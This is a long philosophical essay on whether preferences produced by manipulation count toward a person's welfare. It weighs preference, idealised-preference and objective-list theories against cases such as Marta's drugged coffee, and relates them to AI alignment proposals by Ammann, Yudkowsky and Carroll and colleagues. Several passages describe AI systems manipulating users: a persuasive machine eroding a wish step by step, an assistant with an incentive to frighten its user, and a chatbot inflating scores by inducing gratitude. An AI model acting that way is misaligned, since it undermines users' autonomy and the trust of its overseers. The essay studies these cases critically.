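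The half-weight view avoids the worst results, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weight. With the numbers above, the drug is a loss for Marta if induced satisfactions count for less than five-sixths of ordinary ones, and a gain if they count for more. The same threshold determines whether a forced antidote would do her good in any later month. At half weight, the bees are worth 3 a month to her and the book would be worth 5, so the view implies that she would be better off with the antidote she refuses. It would help if the discount shrank with time. After ten years, the history of Marta's love of beekeeping includes not only the drug that started it but also the winters when she nearly lost the bees and her decisions to carry on.

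Sumner's condition need not imply that her new life is worth nothing either. If manipulation makes her judgement of her life inauthentic, we can no longer use that judgement to measure how well off she is. Her welfare may then be unknown rather than zero.

The claim about compensation is the easiest of the three to defend, and a preference-satisfaction theorist can accept it without changing the theory. It explains much of what people feel about Marta, including the sense that her friend still owes her something even though she is happy. But it is a claim about what he owes her, so it does not support the view that a preference needs the right history before satisfying it can benefit someone.

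### Legitimate value change and AI

In AI research, Nora Ammann has given the fullest version of this view in the series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. A 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument. Human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are becoming better at influencing them. Ammann therefore thinks that designers have to prevent systems from causing illegitimate changes or obstructing legitimate ones.

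Ammann's main examples are three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he understands what his friend hears in jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Since Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste, the objection to what happened to Elsa must be to how she acquired it. Finley, who had no opinion about jazz, becomes obsessed after a recommender system shows them a stream of videos about it. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous.

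Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. He also had an inkling of what he was looking for, which Ammann, following the philosopher Agnes Callard, treats as a reason for pursuing a value he could not yet fully appreciate. She regards the proposal as a starting point that needs testing against cases such as parenting and education.

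The account can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their numbers are identical. Diana is directing the change if she signed up with her AI trainer because she wanted to exercise more and can silence it whenever she likes, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Lock-in, which initial scoring encourages, is also objectionable on Ammann's account. For example, an assistant that suggests hobbies based only on the values someone already has may keep him from discovering new values. Ammann also worries about measures that stand in for values, such as school grades, because people who attend only to the measure stop noticing what it leaves out and so have less chance to correct their idea of what matters.

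One commenter objected that a good change might be impossible to interrupt, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann agreed that people can benefit from committing themselves in advance. She also accepted that her criterion would forbid some changes that everyone might welcome, such as pressing a button that made the whole world peaceful. She would rather lose those benefits than risk what might happen if designers gave up on legitimacy. That is a reasonable policy for powerful systems, but her argument is about risk and doesn't settle whether someone the button made peaceful would be worse off.

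An auditor could check parts of this from outside, using the system's records to see whether a user asked for help in changing, whether anyone told her what the system was doing, and whether she could turn it off. Ammann also draws on *performative power*, a measure that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022 for how much a firm can change the people who use its platform. This measure can show that influence is large, but not that it is illegitimate, since a very good music teacher would also score highly.

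A working off switch is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a persuasive machine reduces Marta's wish to write by 1 per cent in each conversation. After 200 conversations, about 13 per cent of the original wish is left. She could have stopped at any point, but at first each change was too small to notice, and later she no longer minded. The auditor would find that she had full control throughout. Her friend's offer of an antidote is the same sort of off switch.

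A better check would apply Christman's condition before the change happens. Developers could pick some users at random, tell them how the system chooses what to show them and how it tends to affect people, and see whether those users still change as much as the rest. If the effect disappeared, that would suggest users reject this kind of influence when they know about it. If it persisted, the result would be harder to interpret, because some influence works even on people who fully understand it. Noggle, for example, was sure that he could handle the knife safely but still drew back his hand.

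On his theory, we can also find out which quasi-belief Hansel acquired by seeing whether he works harder when he is hungry or when his self-esteem is low. Similarly, if people keep returning to a companion chatbot after they have stopped expecting to enjoy it, conditioning is a likely explanation. Researchers can look for such habits without asking people what they approve of. They would not find one in Marta, who expects to enjoy her bees and does enjoy them.

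## The view that only idealised preferences count

Marta is right about how much she will enjoy her bees, but many other manipulated people want something only because they are mistaken about it. On one family of views, a person's welfare depends on their idealised preferences, the ones they would have if fully informed and reasoning well. On these views, the history of a desire matters only if it has left the person misinformed or reasoning badly.

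### Three ways to idealise a preference

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and no faults in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so these are good for Lonnie, even if he dislikes the idea.

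Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's position, because what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may be different. For example, someone who knows everything has no wish to learn more, but learning more may be good for Lonnie. The liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are. Lonnie-Plus gets the answer right because he knows those facts.

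A desire passes Richard Brandt's 1979 test if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The test has no separate adviser. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the person has to take in the facts while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting them. Repetition is useful because some desires outlast the beliefs behind them. Jack already knows that barking at neckties prevents nothing, so telling him again won't remove his desire to bark, but having him picture it vividly a hundred times might. One question raised in the notes is why Brandt counts only facts that science has already established. A desire for a drug whose dangers nobody has discovered could pass his test but fail Railton's.

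Another doubt in the notes is whether exposure to the truth corrects desires, since it might destroy some that involve no mistake. If someone showed Marta accurate close-up films of bee parasites every morning for a month, she might go off beekeeping, but this would show only that she is squeamish.

Arneson proposed his own version in 1990, sixteen years before he published his pill example. Voorhoeve reports in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that, on this version, a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have on her own behalf if she deliberated without limit, calmly, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. Arneson thought a government could use this standard without deciding what a good life is, because each person's considered evaluations would settle that for her.

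### Which manipulated desires the facts remove

These theories deal well with influence that works through false beliefs. If a chatbot has falsely told a traveller that her trip is booked, or talked a customer into the wrong television, correct information restores the preference each would otherwise have had.

Idealised preferences can also distinguish Bob from Diana, which no scoring rule can do. If Bob's interest in conspiracy theories depends on believing them, it would probably fade once he knew the truth. Diana, however, is unlikely to regret her trainer's nudges if she learns more about exercise. We can reach this verdict without investigating how either of them acquired their preferences.

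But neither Arneson's pill nor Marta's drug creates any false beliefs. If a manipulator changes what someone wants for its own sake and then tells them the whole truth, that person may still have the new desire.

### Two informed people who disagree

We could idealise Marta as she was before the drug or as she is in the spring. Suppose both versions know every relevant fact and agree on how well each life would do in three respects, scored out of 10. They differ only in how much weight they give to each:

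| What each life offers | Book | Bees | Weight before the drug | Weight in the spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding the village's past | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Caring for living things | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If we multiply each score by its weight and add the results, the earlier Marta gives the book 34 and the bees 20, while the later Marta gives the book 18 and the bees 36. Both also know she would be glad of whichever life she got. More information cannot make them agree, because the drug changed the weights and neither is wrong about a fact. To call one set of weights mistaken, we would have to rely on a standard other than what an informed person prefers.

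Railton's definition doesn't settle the choice between them, because in a footnote he ties a person's good to a time. Something is good for Marta at a given time if it serves an interest grounded in the facts about her at that time. So the book is good for her before the coffee, and the bees are good for her in the spring. Railton says the evolution of interests raises further issues, but he doesn't pursue them.

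His adviser does narrow the disagreement. Suppose the drug had no antidote, and we asked the earlier Marta's adviser what she would want if she were stuck with a love of bees and no interest in the book. She would presumably say that Marta should keep bees. The two advisers disagree when Marta's preferences are open to choice, as they were before the drug and are again once her friend offers the antidote.

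### Voorhoeve's argument about preferences for preferences

Voorhoeve calls a person's preferences *limited* when they rank situations while her tastes and values stay fixed, and *extended* when they rank combinations of a situation and a set of tastes and values. Two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes have the same limited preferences about food. But if only one of them would gladly give up his taste for fine food in exchange for a love of music, their extended preferences differ.

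Voorhoeve argues that a preference-based measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because people care deeply about what they care about. Someone committed to a friend is ready to keep their affection for her alive. A person who was indifferent to her own values, or who ranked possible values only by how easy they were to satisfy, could not have such commitments.

The difficulty is that extended preferences can change too. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. All his preferences, before and after the change, are already idealised. Paul rates each combination of circumstances and values from 0 to 1. As an artist, he gives 0 to struggling at art with a banker's values and 1 to succeeding at art with an artist's values. He gives his present life 0.8, which means he is indifferent between keeping it and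 a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, but he would give it 1 if he became that banker.

Voorhoeve considers three ways to measure Paul's welfare:

- We could judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. Becoming a banker then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, although he now thinks it would make him worse off. Help in becoming a banker would also be worth more to him than help in remaining an artist.
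- We could judge everything by the preferences he has now. His life as a banker then stays at 0.3 even while he is living it and thinks it the best possible. Turning him back into an artist would count as a benefit, although he would no longer want it.
- We could average his preferences, weighted by how long he holds each set. If he has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would count as improving his welfare even though he sees no value in them.

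Real-time and initial scoring still conflict after the preferences are idealised, even when no manipulation is involved. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's values changed through contact with friends or the passage of time, without coercion, damage to his thinking or unduly limited options. Someone might disqualify Marta's new preferences because of the drug, but that reason does not apply to Paul's.

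Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for another measure of welfare and suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. The list would include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

Comparing 0.8 with 1 raises the same doubt as Bob's numbers. Each scale has a maximum of 1 by definition, so the comparison assumes that the best life by a banker's standards is worth as much as the best life by an artist's. Without this assumption, we can't say that Paul's welfare has risen, but the artist and the banker still rank the two lives in opposite orders.

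How damaging this is depends on what we want from the theory. Voorhoeve wants a public standard that agrees, as far as possible, with each person's own view of their good, and no single ranking can agree with both the artist and the banker. Heathwood isn't looking for such a standard, so he can accept that Paul's commitment to art stops counting once Paul has lost it. Voorhoeve would say that Heathwood then ignores one of the things people care about most.

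### Whether coherence can settle it

Reasoning well may also include making one's desires fit together. *The Desire Machine* considers the proposal that a change of desire is rational if and only if it brings a person closer to a fully coherent set of desires. In such a set, for example, she does not want both a thing and its opposite, she wants the means to her ends, and she does not want to lose any of her desires. Someone who wants everything that happens may have coherent desires, but those desires do not coherently extend the ones she had before the surgery. Marta's drug would presumably fail the test for the same reason.

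Forrester raises three objections:

- **Desires lack an equivalent of observation.** When people make their beliefs coherent, new observations keep those beliefs tied to the world. It is unclear what would do this for desires. Dorsey suggests using people's judgements of lives they have actually lived, but each person has lived only one life, which is too little evidence to guide changes of desire.
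- **Coherence approves the wrong changes.** What an adult wants is hardly a coherent extension of what she wanted at five, but nothing has gone wrong. Someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, although it would be better for her to have some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with the rest of his desires.
- **Coherence does not explain welfare.** The test can tell a person not to enter the desire machine, but she would still have more satisfied desires inside. A desire theorist would have to say that she ought to stay out even though she would be better off going in.

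Counting only coherent desires towards welfare would not answer the last objection. Someone who has been through the machine has coherent desires by then, so satisfying them would still count towards that person's welfare.

In Marta's case, the test favours whichever preferences she has when we apply it. Before the coffee it counts against the drug, and in the spring it counts against the antidote. Gradual persuasion could also pass the test. Suppose Marta wants to finish the book but is tired and wants to rest. She could resolve the conflict by weakening either wish. A persuasive machine could encourage her to want the book a little less each time, making her desires more coherent at every step until she no longer wanted to write it.

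### Extrapolated volition and privileged reward

The best-known AI proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. To help Fred, an AI should act on what he would choose if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He intends the plan to be provisional, so the procedure could be replaced with a better one, or the AI shut down, if that is what humanity would want under these conditions.

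Carroll and colleagues list this proposal as an example of what they call privileged reward. A designer chooses one condition θ* whose judgements are supposed to be the correct ones, and the system maximises

Σₜ R(θ*; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The objective evaluates every step by θ*, whether or not the person is ever in that condition. Correcting people's choices for known biases is another example. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this objective if θ* leads to good behaviour, but a designer must decide whose judgement counts before choosing θ*. A designer who wants θ* to represent idealised preferences must also specify whom to idealise, by what process, and when to stop.

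A system that begins with Marta in the spring will idealise someone whom the drug has already changed. Yudkowsky's formula may strengthen the drug's effect, because the person she now wishes to be is a more devoted beekeeper. His proposal includes all of humanity, partly so that the programmers' values don't decide the outcome, and one drugged woman would therefore have very little influence on the result. Including everyone gives less protection if persuasive machines have already changed what millions of people want. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different, equally self-consistent results. He is content with any of these results if the world it produces is a good place to live, but that requires a further judgement about which results are good.

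Railton acknowledges that informing someone may change the preferences we are trying to discover. He also notes that his argument that there is a definite answer assumes that the order in which a person learns things doesn't matter in the end. If Marta would become devoted to whichever subject she studied first, a manipulator could choose her idealised preferences by choosing what she studies first.

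Conversation may be a more powerful means of changing preferences. *New circumstances, new values?*, an online post, imagines an AI that can rewrite someone's goals in ten pleasant minutes. Most of us would say beforehand that a ten-minute talk with someone we disagree with is harmless, so a system that relied on our stated preferences would permit the conversation. One reader replied that people consistently want to keep control of their own minds but don't foresee what this conversation would do. On this view, full information would lead them to refuse it. This is a good answer if the system can explain the danger without influencing people in the same way, but the explanation may itself be a conversation.

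Another reader argued that "extrapolating" someone's true goals partly means adding goals they never had. Yudkowsky's process also includes the influence people would have on one another as they developed together. He suggests that some of this influence might not be worth extrapolating, such as whatever would lead people to the most appealing trashy television. Someone, or the extrapolated people themselves, must therefore decide which influences count.

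Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree; at a medium distance, it would become obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument; at a long distance, it would make no sense to them. He thinks a human friend should stop where the other person would readily agree, and that if they have heard the argument and still disagree, "that settles it". By this rule, Marta's friend should have left her coffee alone.

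Yudkowsky thinks that an AI might go further, but that distant selves should have more power to prevent things than to promote them. If our unimaginably advanced selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying it, but not filling our lives with it. This caution limits what a manipulated extrapolation could make the AI do. But at medium distance, being obvious in retrospect is a weak test, because Marta's new life also seems obviously right to her now.

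One safeguard is to let a present-day person inspect the outcome and approve or reject it, a role Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge. He doubts this too, because an American from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000, including changes we now regard as moral progress. The veto would protect people against manipulation only by giving their earlier preferences the final say.

Even with a well-chosen θ*, a system may change the person it serves, as Derek's assistant did under initial scoring. If the idealised Marta wants a finished book and the actual Marta writes faster when she is afraid of failing, the system has an incentive to frighten her, and she may come to hate writing.

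### When a person's values change without a mistake

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats informed preferences as a partial solution. If someone's preferences change only because they learn more about the world or about what they enjoy, a system can aim for what they would want once they had learned it. With models of how people reason, it might also aim for what they would want after thinking harder about their values.

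But people's values also drift, and sometimes people choose to change them or a new way of life transforms them. In these cases, the later preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Paul can be equally well informed as an artist and as a banker, so his idealised preferences depend on when the system infers them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors also consider combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. A designer would then have to decide how much weight to give each self, and would be treating one continuous person as a collection of separate people.

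They propose that an assistant should meet a standard of good assistance that the people affected have agreed on, instead of maximising any set of preferences. Such a standard could forbid drugging Marta even if no one had decided which of her preferences are the idealised ones. It would still have to specify what an assistant may do when Paul, fully informed, asks for help to stop caring about art.

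## The view that the thing wanted must be worth wanting

Even with full information, Voorhoeve's Paul is left with two opposed rankings, but we could still choose between them if either the artist's life or the banker's were better for him whatever he preferred. One family of views holds that a person's welfare depends at least partly on whether the things in their life are worth wanting, so on these views one of the two lives may well be better for him regardless of his preferences.

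### A list of goods

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not they want them. Most lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and many add health, pleasure and the experience of beauty. A list usually names only kinds of goods, so it can imply that friendship is good for Marta without specifying who her friends should be.

Arneson gave up his earlier theory of idealised preferences and moved to this view in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). He asks there which life is best *for the person*, which may not be the morally best life. He uses the pill example in his 2006 essay *Desire Formation and Human Good* to illustrate what he thinks desire theories get wrong. Judged by a list of goods, someone who took the pill would lose love, friendship and understanding, and gain little except enjoyment.

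A list also lets us compare Marta's two lives using weights that no drug can change. If enjoyment, understanding and caring for living things count equally, the scores used earlier give the book 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 and the bees 8 + 1 + 9 = 18. If understanding counts double, the book gets 25 and the bees 19. The theory can therefore settle the dispute between the earlier and the later Marta only once someone has defended the weights, and the result may favour the bees.

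The usual objection to objective-list theories is that they can count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. A woman might have learning, loyal friends and a distinguished career but care about none of them, and it is hard to believe that she would be doing well. Hybrid theories try to avoid this problem by counting something as good for a person only if she wants it and it is worth wanting.

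### Desires weighted by what they are for

*The Desire Machine* ends by proposing a theory of this kind. Forrester starts from the idea that attitudes can fit their objects or fail to. Fear fits something that could harm you, admiration fits something admirable, and belief fits what is true. He thinks that a desire represents its object as good, so it fits to the extent that the object really is desirable. A satisfied desire then adds more to a person's welfare the more fitting it is. If stronger desires also count for more, as on Heathwood's theory, this gives

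welfare = Σ (intensity × fittingness), added up over satisfied desires.

Suppose fittingness runs from 0 to 1. A woman has three strong desires for worthwhile things, and all three are satisfied. The desire machine replaces them with 200 weak desires for whatever happens to be the case:

| | Satisfied desires | Intensity of each | Fittingness of each | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
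| Before the machine | 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 30 | 27 |
| After the machine | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |

An ordinary desire theory recommends the machine by 200 to 30, while the weighted theory recommends staying out by 27 to 20.

This result depends on the number of desires. The machine makes people want *everything* that happens, so there is no reason to stop at 200. With 300 desires, the weighted total is 30. Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still do someone a little good. If it does, enough of these small benefits will outweigh the good in any ordinary life. He could avoid this by giving the worst desires no weight or a negative weight. With a negative weight, satisfying a wish for injustice would make a person worse off.

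Even then, many of the things that happen are good. The woman now wants every patient who recovers to recover, and that desire is fitting. A hundred such desires, each with an intensity of 1 and a fittingness of 0.9, would add 90 to her total. To exclude them, the theory needs a limit on which events can benefit her. Heathwood's simple theory had the same problem with the recovery of a stranger on a train. The lethargy that follows may better explain what people lose in the machine, but that explanation relies on the value of achievement, as an objective list does, rather than on a weighted sum of desires.

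### Worse lives that nobody caused

Both versions can explain how a life may have become worse even if nobody did anything wrong in bringing about the change. Suppose Arneson never takes a pill but drifts into the same life over ten years. Nobody deceives him, and he could have stopped at any point. Theories that judge a desire by its history give little reason to call this change bad. A theory that puts his original preferences first does count it as bad, but would count a drift from television to philosophy as equally bad. A list theorist can say that the first drift was bad for him and the second would have been good.

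The same reasoning lets us tell Bob's case from Diana's without asking what either of them agreed to, because Bob's new interest leaves him with less knowledge, while Diana's exercise improves her health.

However, these theories provide less basis for judging how someone acquired a good taste. Elsa's cult gave her a love of jazz as fitting as the one Daniel developed by listening. If the cult harmed her, the harm must be something else, such as the loss of friends or damage to her judgement.

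### Forced improvement

The following case reverses Arneson's. Leon is fifty and spends his days watching game shows. He has tried other things and found them dull, and he is content. His sister thinks he is wasting his life, so she drugs his coffee. By the following year he has trained as a nurse, reads widely and has close friends for the first time. He is also often tired and disappointed, because his new aims are hard to achieve.

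Suppose that Leon's old desires gave him 10 units of satisfaction a day with a fittingness of 0.2, and that his new ones give him 6 with a fittingness of 0.8. He has lost 4 units of satisfaction a day, but if we weight satisfaction by fittingness, his daily welfare has risen from 2 to 4.8. The nurse's life would also rank higher on an objective list. A preference-satisfaction theorist, who had to approve of the pill for Arneson, can say that Leon's sister has harmed him. An objective theorist can reject the pill for Arneson but appears to have to approve of what she did to Leon, even though he refused beforehand and is less satisfied afterwards.

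One reply is that autonomy is itself on the list, so a forced pill destroys one good while it creates others. We have reason to include autonomy even apart from cases involving drugs, since most of us would think something was missing from the life of a woman whose parents chose her career and her husband for her, even if they chose well.

But this reply works only if autonomy has the right weight. If losing autonomy lowers Leon's well-being by 1 unit a day, his new life is worth 3.8 and the drug is still good for him, but if the loss is 3 units, his new life is worth 1.8 and the drug is bad for him. Someone who chooses 3 in order to condemn the sister has only added the desired verdict to the theory. To justify the figure, we would have to derive it from other cases, for instance by asking how much worse a career a woman should accept in order to choose it herself. The answer is probably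 "somewhat worse", which suggests a moderate weight that a large enough improvement would outweigh. If nothing could outweigh the loss of autonomy, that would also count against treating severe depression in someone who refuses help.

It also matters what autonomy means. If it is the ability to reflect on one's life and direct it, Leon may have more of it as a nurse than he had in front of the television, so putting autonomy on the list would count in favour of the drug. If it means that a person's values came about in the right way, the list now includes a requirement about history and faces the same difficulty of distinguishing bad histories from ordinary upbringing.

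Another reply adds something like Dworkin's endorsement constraint, so that a good benefits people only if they endorse it. This rules out the claim that Leon benefits from being forced to attend nursing lectures that he goes on hating. It does not rule out the claim that he benefits from the drug, because the drug makes him value nursing. Forrester's theory has the same limitation, because it requires only that Leon want what he gets.

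The remaining reply is that the sister benefited Leon but wronged him. It is the most defensible of the three and requires no change to the list. But preference-satisfaction theorists say the same about Marta, so a list theorist who relies on this reply can't use our dislike of *forced* pills as evidence against the rival theory. The fair comparison is between accidents. If Leon had swallowed the drug by mistake, many people would call it a stroke of luck, even though he had been content before. Few would say the same of someone who wandered into the desire machine. That difference is some evidence that the worth of what people want affects how well off they are.

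### Equal swaps

Theories based on worth are weakest where one good thing replaces another. Suppose a pill makes Arneson stop loving Sam and start loving Alex, who is just as kind and clever and loves him in return. He leaves one happy marriage for another. His life contains as much love as before, and if each love has an intensity of 10 and a fittingness of 0.9, multiplying them gives 9 units either way. Yet most people would refuse this pill, and the thought of taking it would horrify them more than the thought of taking up a duller hobby.

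Forrester has one possible reply here, because he holds that what is desirable can differ between individuals. For example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him to. Sam might likewise be more desirable for Arneson than Alex is, although a stranger would find them equally desirable.

This depends on what makes Sam special. If it is Arneson's love for Sam, the pill removes it. If it is their twenty years together, that history remains, and he now loves Alex more than their short acquaintance justifies. This mismatch explains part of what is wrong, but it disappears as he and Alex build a history of their own, and it would hardly exist if he had taken the pill a month after his wedding. Before taking it, he would not have been reassured to hear that his love for Alex would become fitting in time. He wants to stay with Sam, but the theory can count that wish only as one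 desire among others, which the pill replaces with an equally good one. A preference-affecting view explains the loss more directly, because it does not count the new love as a gain.

Marta's case is close to an equal swap, since a village history and four well-kept hives are both worth caring about. Unless we can defend weights that clearly favour the book, the worth of her aims explains very little of our discomfort.

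### Who decides what is worth wanting

Several recent proposals in AI replace preferences with a richer account of what is good for people. Each has to give someone the authority to decide what that account includes.

The simplest arrangement lets the designers decide what is worth wanting. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores chatbots' answers with a fixed set of weighted questions. An answer can earn 0.25 for being concise, 3 for referring to any principle of the relevant dimension of flourishing, and 5 for agreeing with at least three-quarters of those principles. A user's later gratitude can't change these weights, so a chatbot couldn't raise its score by manipulating users into feeling grateful, but users also have no say in the principles.

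*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects aggregated preferences as a target and proposes a minimum standard that requires systems to be honest and accurate even when people would prefer flattery. It defends this standard on the grounds that people would want it on reflection. The standard is therefore justified by idealised preferences, although the people who write it decide what those preferences are.

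Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* measures value by how far something expands people's lasting ability to flourish, across physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Ruan supplies these dimensions and allows others to extend them, but she argues that the weights and minimum levels are not technical facts and need democratic, professional and community justification, with participation by the people affected.

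Her theory puts autonomy on the list in an unusually strong form. Freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent and the ability to leave are "agency floors", and gains elsewhere can't make up for a breach. This forbids drugging Leon however good a nurse he becomes. Ruan says a floor could be an absolute limit or only a steep penalty, which a large enough improvement would outweigh. The floor on manipulation determines which acts are prohibited, but not whether Leon is worse off. Ruan counts agency as part of value itself, so she would probably say he has lost something, but the floor would protect him even if he hadn't.

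Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to avoid choosing the content of people's values. They argue that a ranking of options mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, because it records what people choose but not why. They propose "thick models of value", in which researchers specify the form a value must take and the people concerned supply the values, much as a grammar constrains the form of sentences but not their content.

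Their main example, Moral Graph Elicitation, has two stages. A language model first interviews people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they pay attention to when they decide, and filters out slogans and things that matter only as a means to something else. One kind of participant began by wanting the chatbot to tell her not to do it because of the Bible, and ended up attending to whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value rather than another in a given situation, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair.

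The form partly determines which values get recorded. For example, excluding wealth as a mere means rules out one view of a good life from the start. The interview may also change people's values rather than just record them. Someone who moves from a biblical prohibition to an interest in mentors may have discovered what they cared about all along, or may have been influenced by a machine that treats one kind of answer as unfinished. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

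They do offer a partial test for good changes of value, which is whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Marta's drug seems to fail, since loving bees corrects no mistake in loving history. The antidote fails too, so a system that used the test would leave her alone at both points, which is attractive. But the test is supposed to apply from the valuer's own perspective, and by the spring Marta might sincerely say that her years at a desk had left out living things. Asking other people whether she has become wiser would avoid that problem, but only by letting them judge what her life should contain, and they might also judge that Leon had become wiser.

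The most permissive proposal leaves the goals to users and communities. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for AI systems that actively support flourishing. They distinguish consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. Leon could ask for an assistant that pushed him towards nursing, or for one that just found him more game shows. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly proposes letting users choose how far a chatbot should challenge them and revise that choice later, but concedes that this doesn't remove all paternalism.

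Consent protects Leon from his sister, but it doesn't help Marta once she has drunk the coffee, because her higher-order goals now concern bees and she would happily authorise an assistant to keep her to them. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what a person says they want, and who may define flourishing. If the user always defines it, the system can no longer object that what Marta wants isn't worth wanting, even after a manipulator has changed what she wants.

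## Whether the cause of a preference matters

Suppose that nobody drugged Marta, and that she came to prefer bees after a winter of thinking about her book. Her preferences before and after, and her gladness in the spring, would be the same as in the original story, but few people would feel that anything had gone wrong. We would expect this difference in our reactions if a preference needs the right history to count. Heathwood thinks that satisfied preferences count whatever produced them, and he suspects that the drug distracts us.

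### Faith without the pill

Heathwood tests our reaction to Faith by replacing the pill with further thought. In his version, she prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought about the decision a little longer, she would come to prefer remaining a pilot, and would go on preferring it. She can choose to be an astronaut now or keep thinking.

Dorsey holds that taking the pill would be imprudent for Faith, because she will want to remain a pilot only if she takes it. But in the new version she will want to remain a pilot only if she keeps thinking, so Dorsey's theory implies that continuing to think would be imprudent. That is hard to believe, since most of us think it prudent to take time over a big decision. Heathwood needs only the weaker claim that Faith has no more reason to stop thinking than to continue.

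Dorsey might reply that thinking improves her judgement and a pill doesn't. Heathwood blocks this reply by stipulating that she already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both lives. She would learn nothing from further thought, and being a pilot would simply start to appeal to her.

Heathwood's stipulation removes the main reason thinking seems a better cause than a pill, which is that it brings reasons and information to mind. Her taste now just happens to change while she is thinking. If our dislike of the pill carries over from real drugs that damage people, we may likewise be comfortable with this version because real reflection usually helps.

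Heathwood finds three distortions in Dorsey's story: aversion to mind-altering pills, Faith's long-standing wish to be an astronaut, and the apparently greater achievement of being one. To remove all three, he describes Riesen, who has to paint his new house. Local rules allow only white or grey, which cost the same and last equally well, and Riesen has never had a wish about the colour of a future house. After vividly imagining both, he prefers white, but he would prefer grey if he thought longer. Thinking longer has no drawbacks, and he knows that he will be glad of whichever colour he chooses and will always prefer it.

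Dorsey's theory seems to imply that Riesen should choose white now and that thinking any longer would be a mistake. Heathwood replies that it doesn't matter what Riesen does. He considers Riesen's case better evidence than Faith's because it lacks the three distortions.

Heathwood is surely right about Riesen, but Riesen's preference isn't a deep commitment, and that may matter. He has preferred white for a few minutes and would lose nothing he cares about by changing his mind, while Faith has cared about her ambition for years. Heathwood sets aside the length of time because Dorsey's argument isn't supposed to depend on it. That is fair to Dorsey, but a critic who thinks people have special reason to keep their deepest commitments won't accept that the depth of a commitment is a distortion.

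We can separate the two factors by adding a case that Heathwood doesn't discuss, in which Riesen takes a pill that makes him prefer grey:

| What changes the preference | A preference he or she hardly cares about | A preference that is central to his or her life |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking longer | Riesen keeps thinking | Faith keeps thinking |
| A pill | Riesen takes a pill | Faith takes a pill |

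Most of us would probably find Riesen's pill peculiar but harmless. If so, an aversion to pills can't explain our reaction to Faith by itself. The importance of her ambition can't explain it by itself either, if we don't mind her giving up the ambition by thinking about it. We seem to react this way only when the cause is artificial and the preference matters to the person. This fits Yu's suggestion that people want to keep the desires central to their identity and don't want anyone to alter their minds artificially. Heathwood could answer that a bias against pills would naturally be strongest when an important preference is at stake.

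### The same mathematics with a different story

Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues use them to argue that even if there is one right way for a system to treat people whose preferences change, we may be unable to identify it from the mathematical structure of the situation.

An objective that uses only this structure has to recommend the same behaviour in both cases. Suppose a system starts at random in one of the two situations, and that it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Any such objective will make it behave wrongly in at least one of them.

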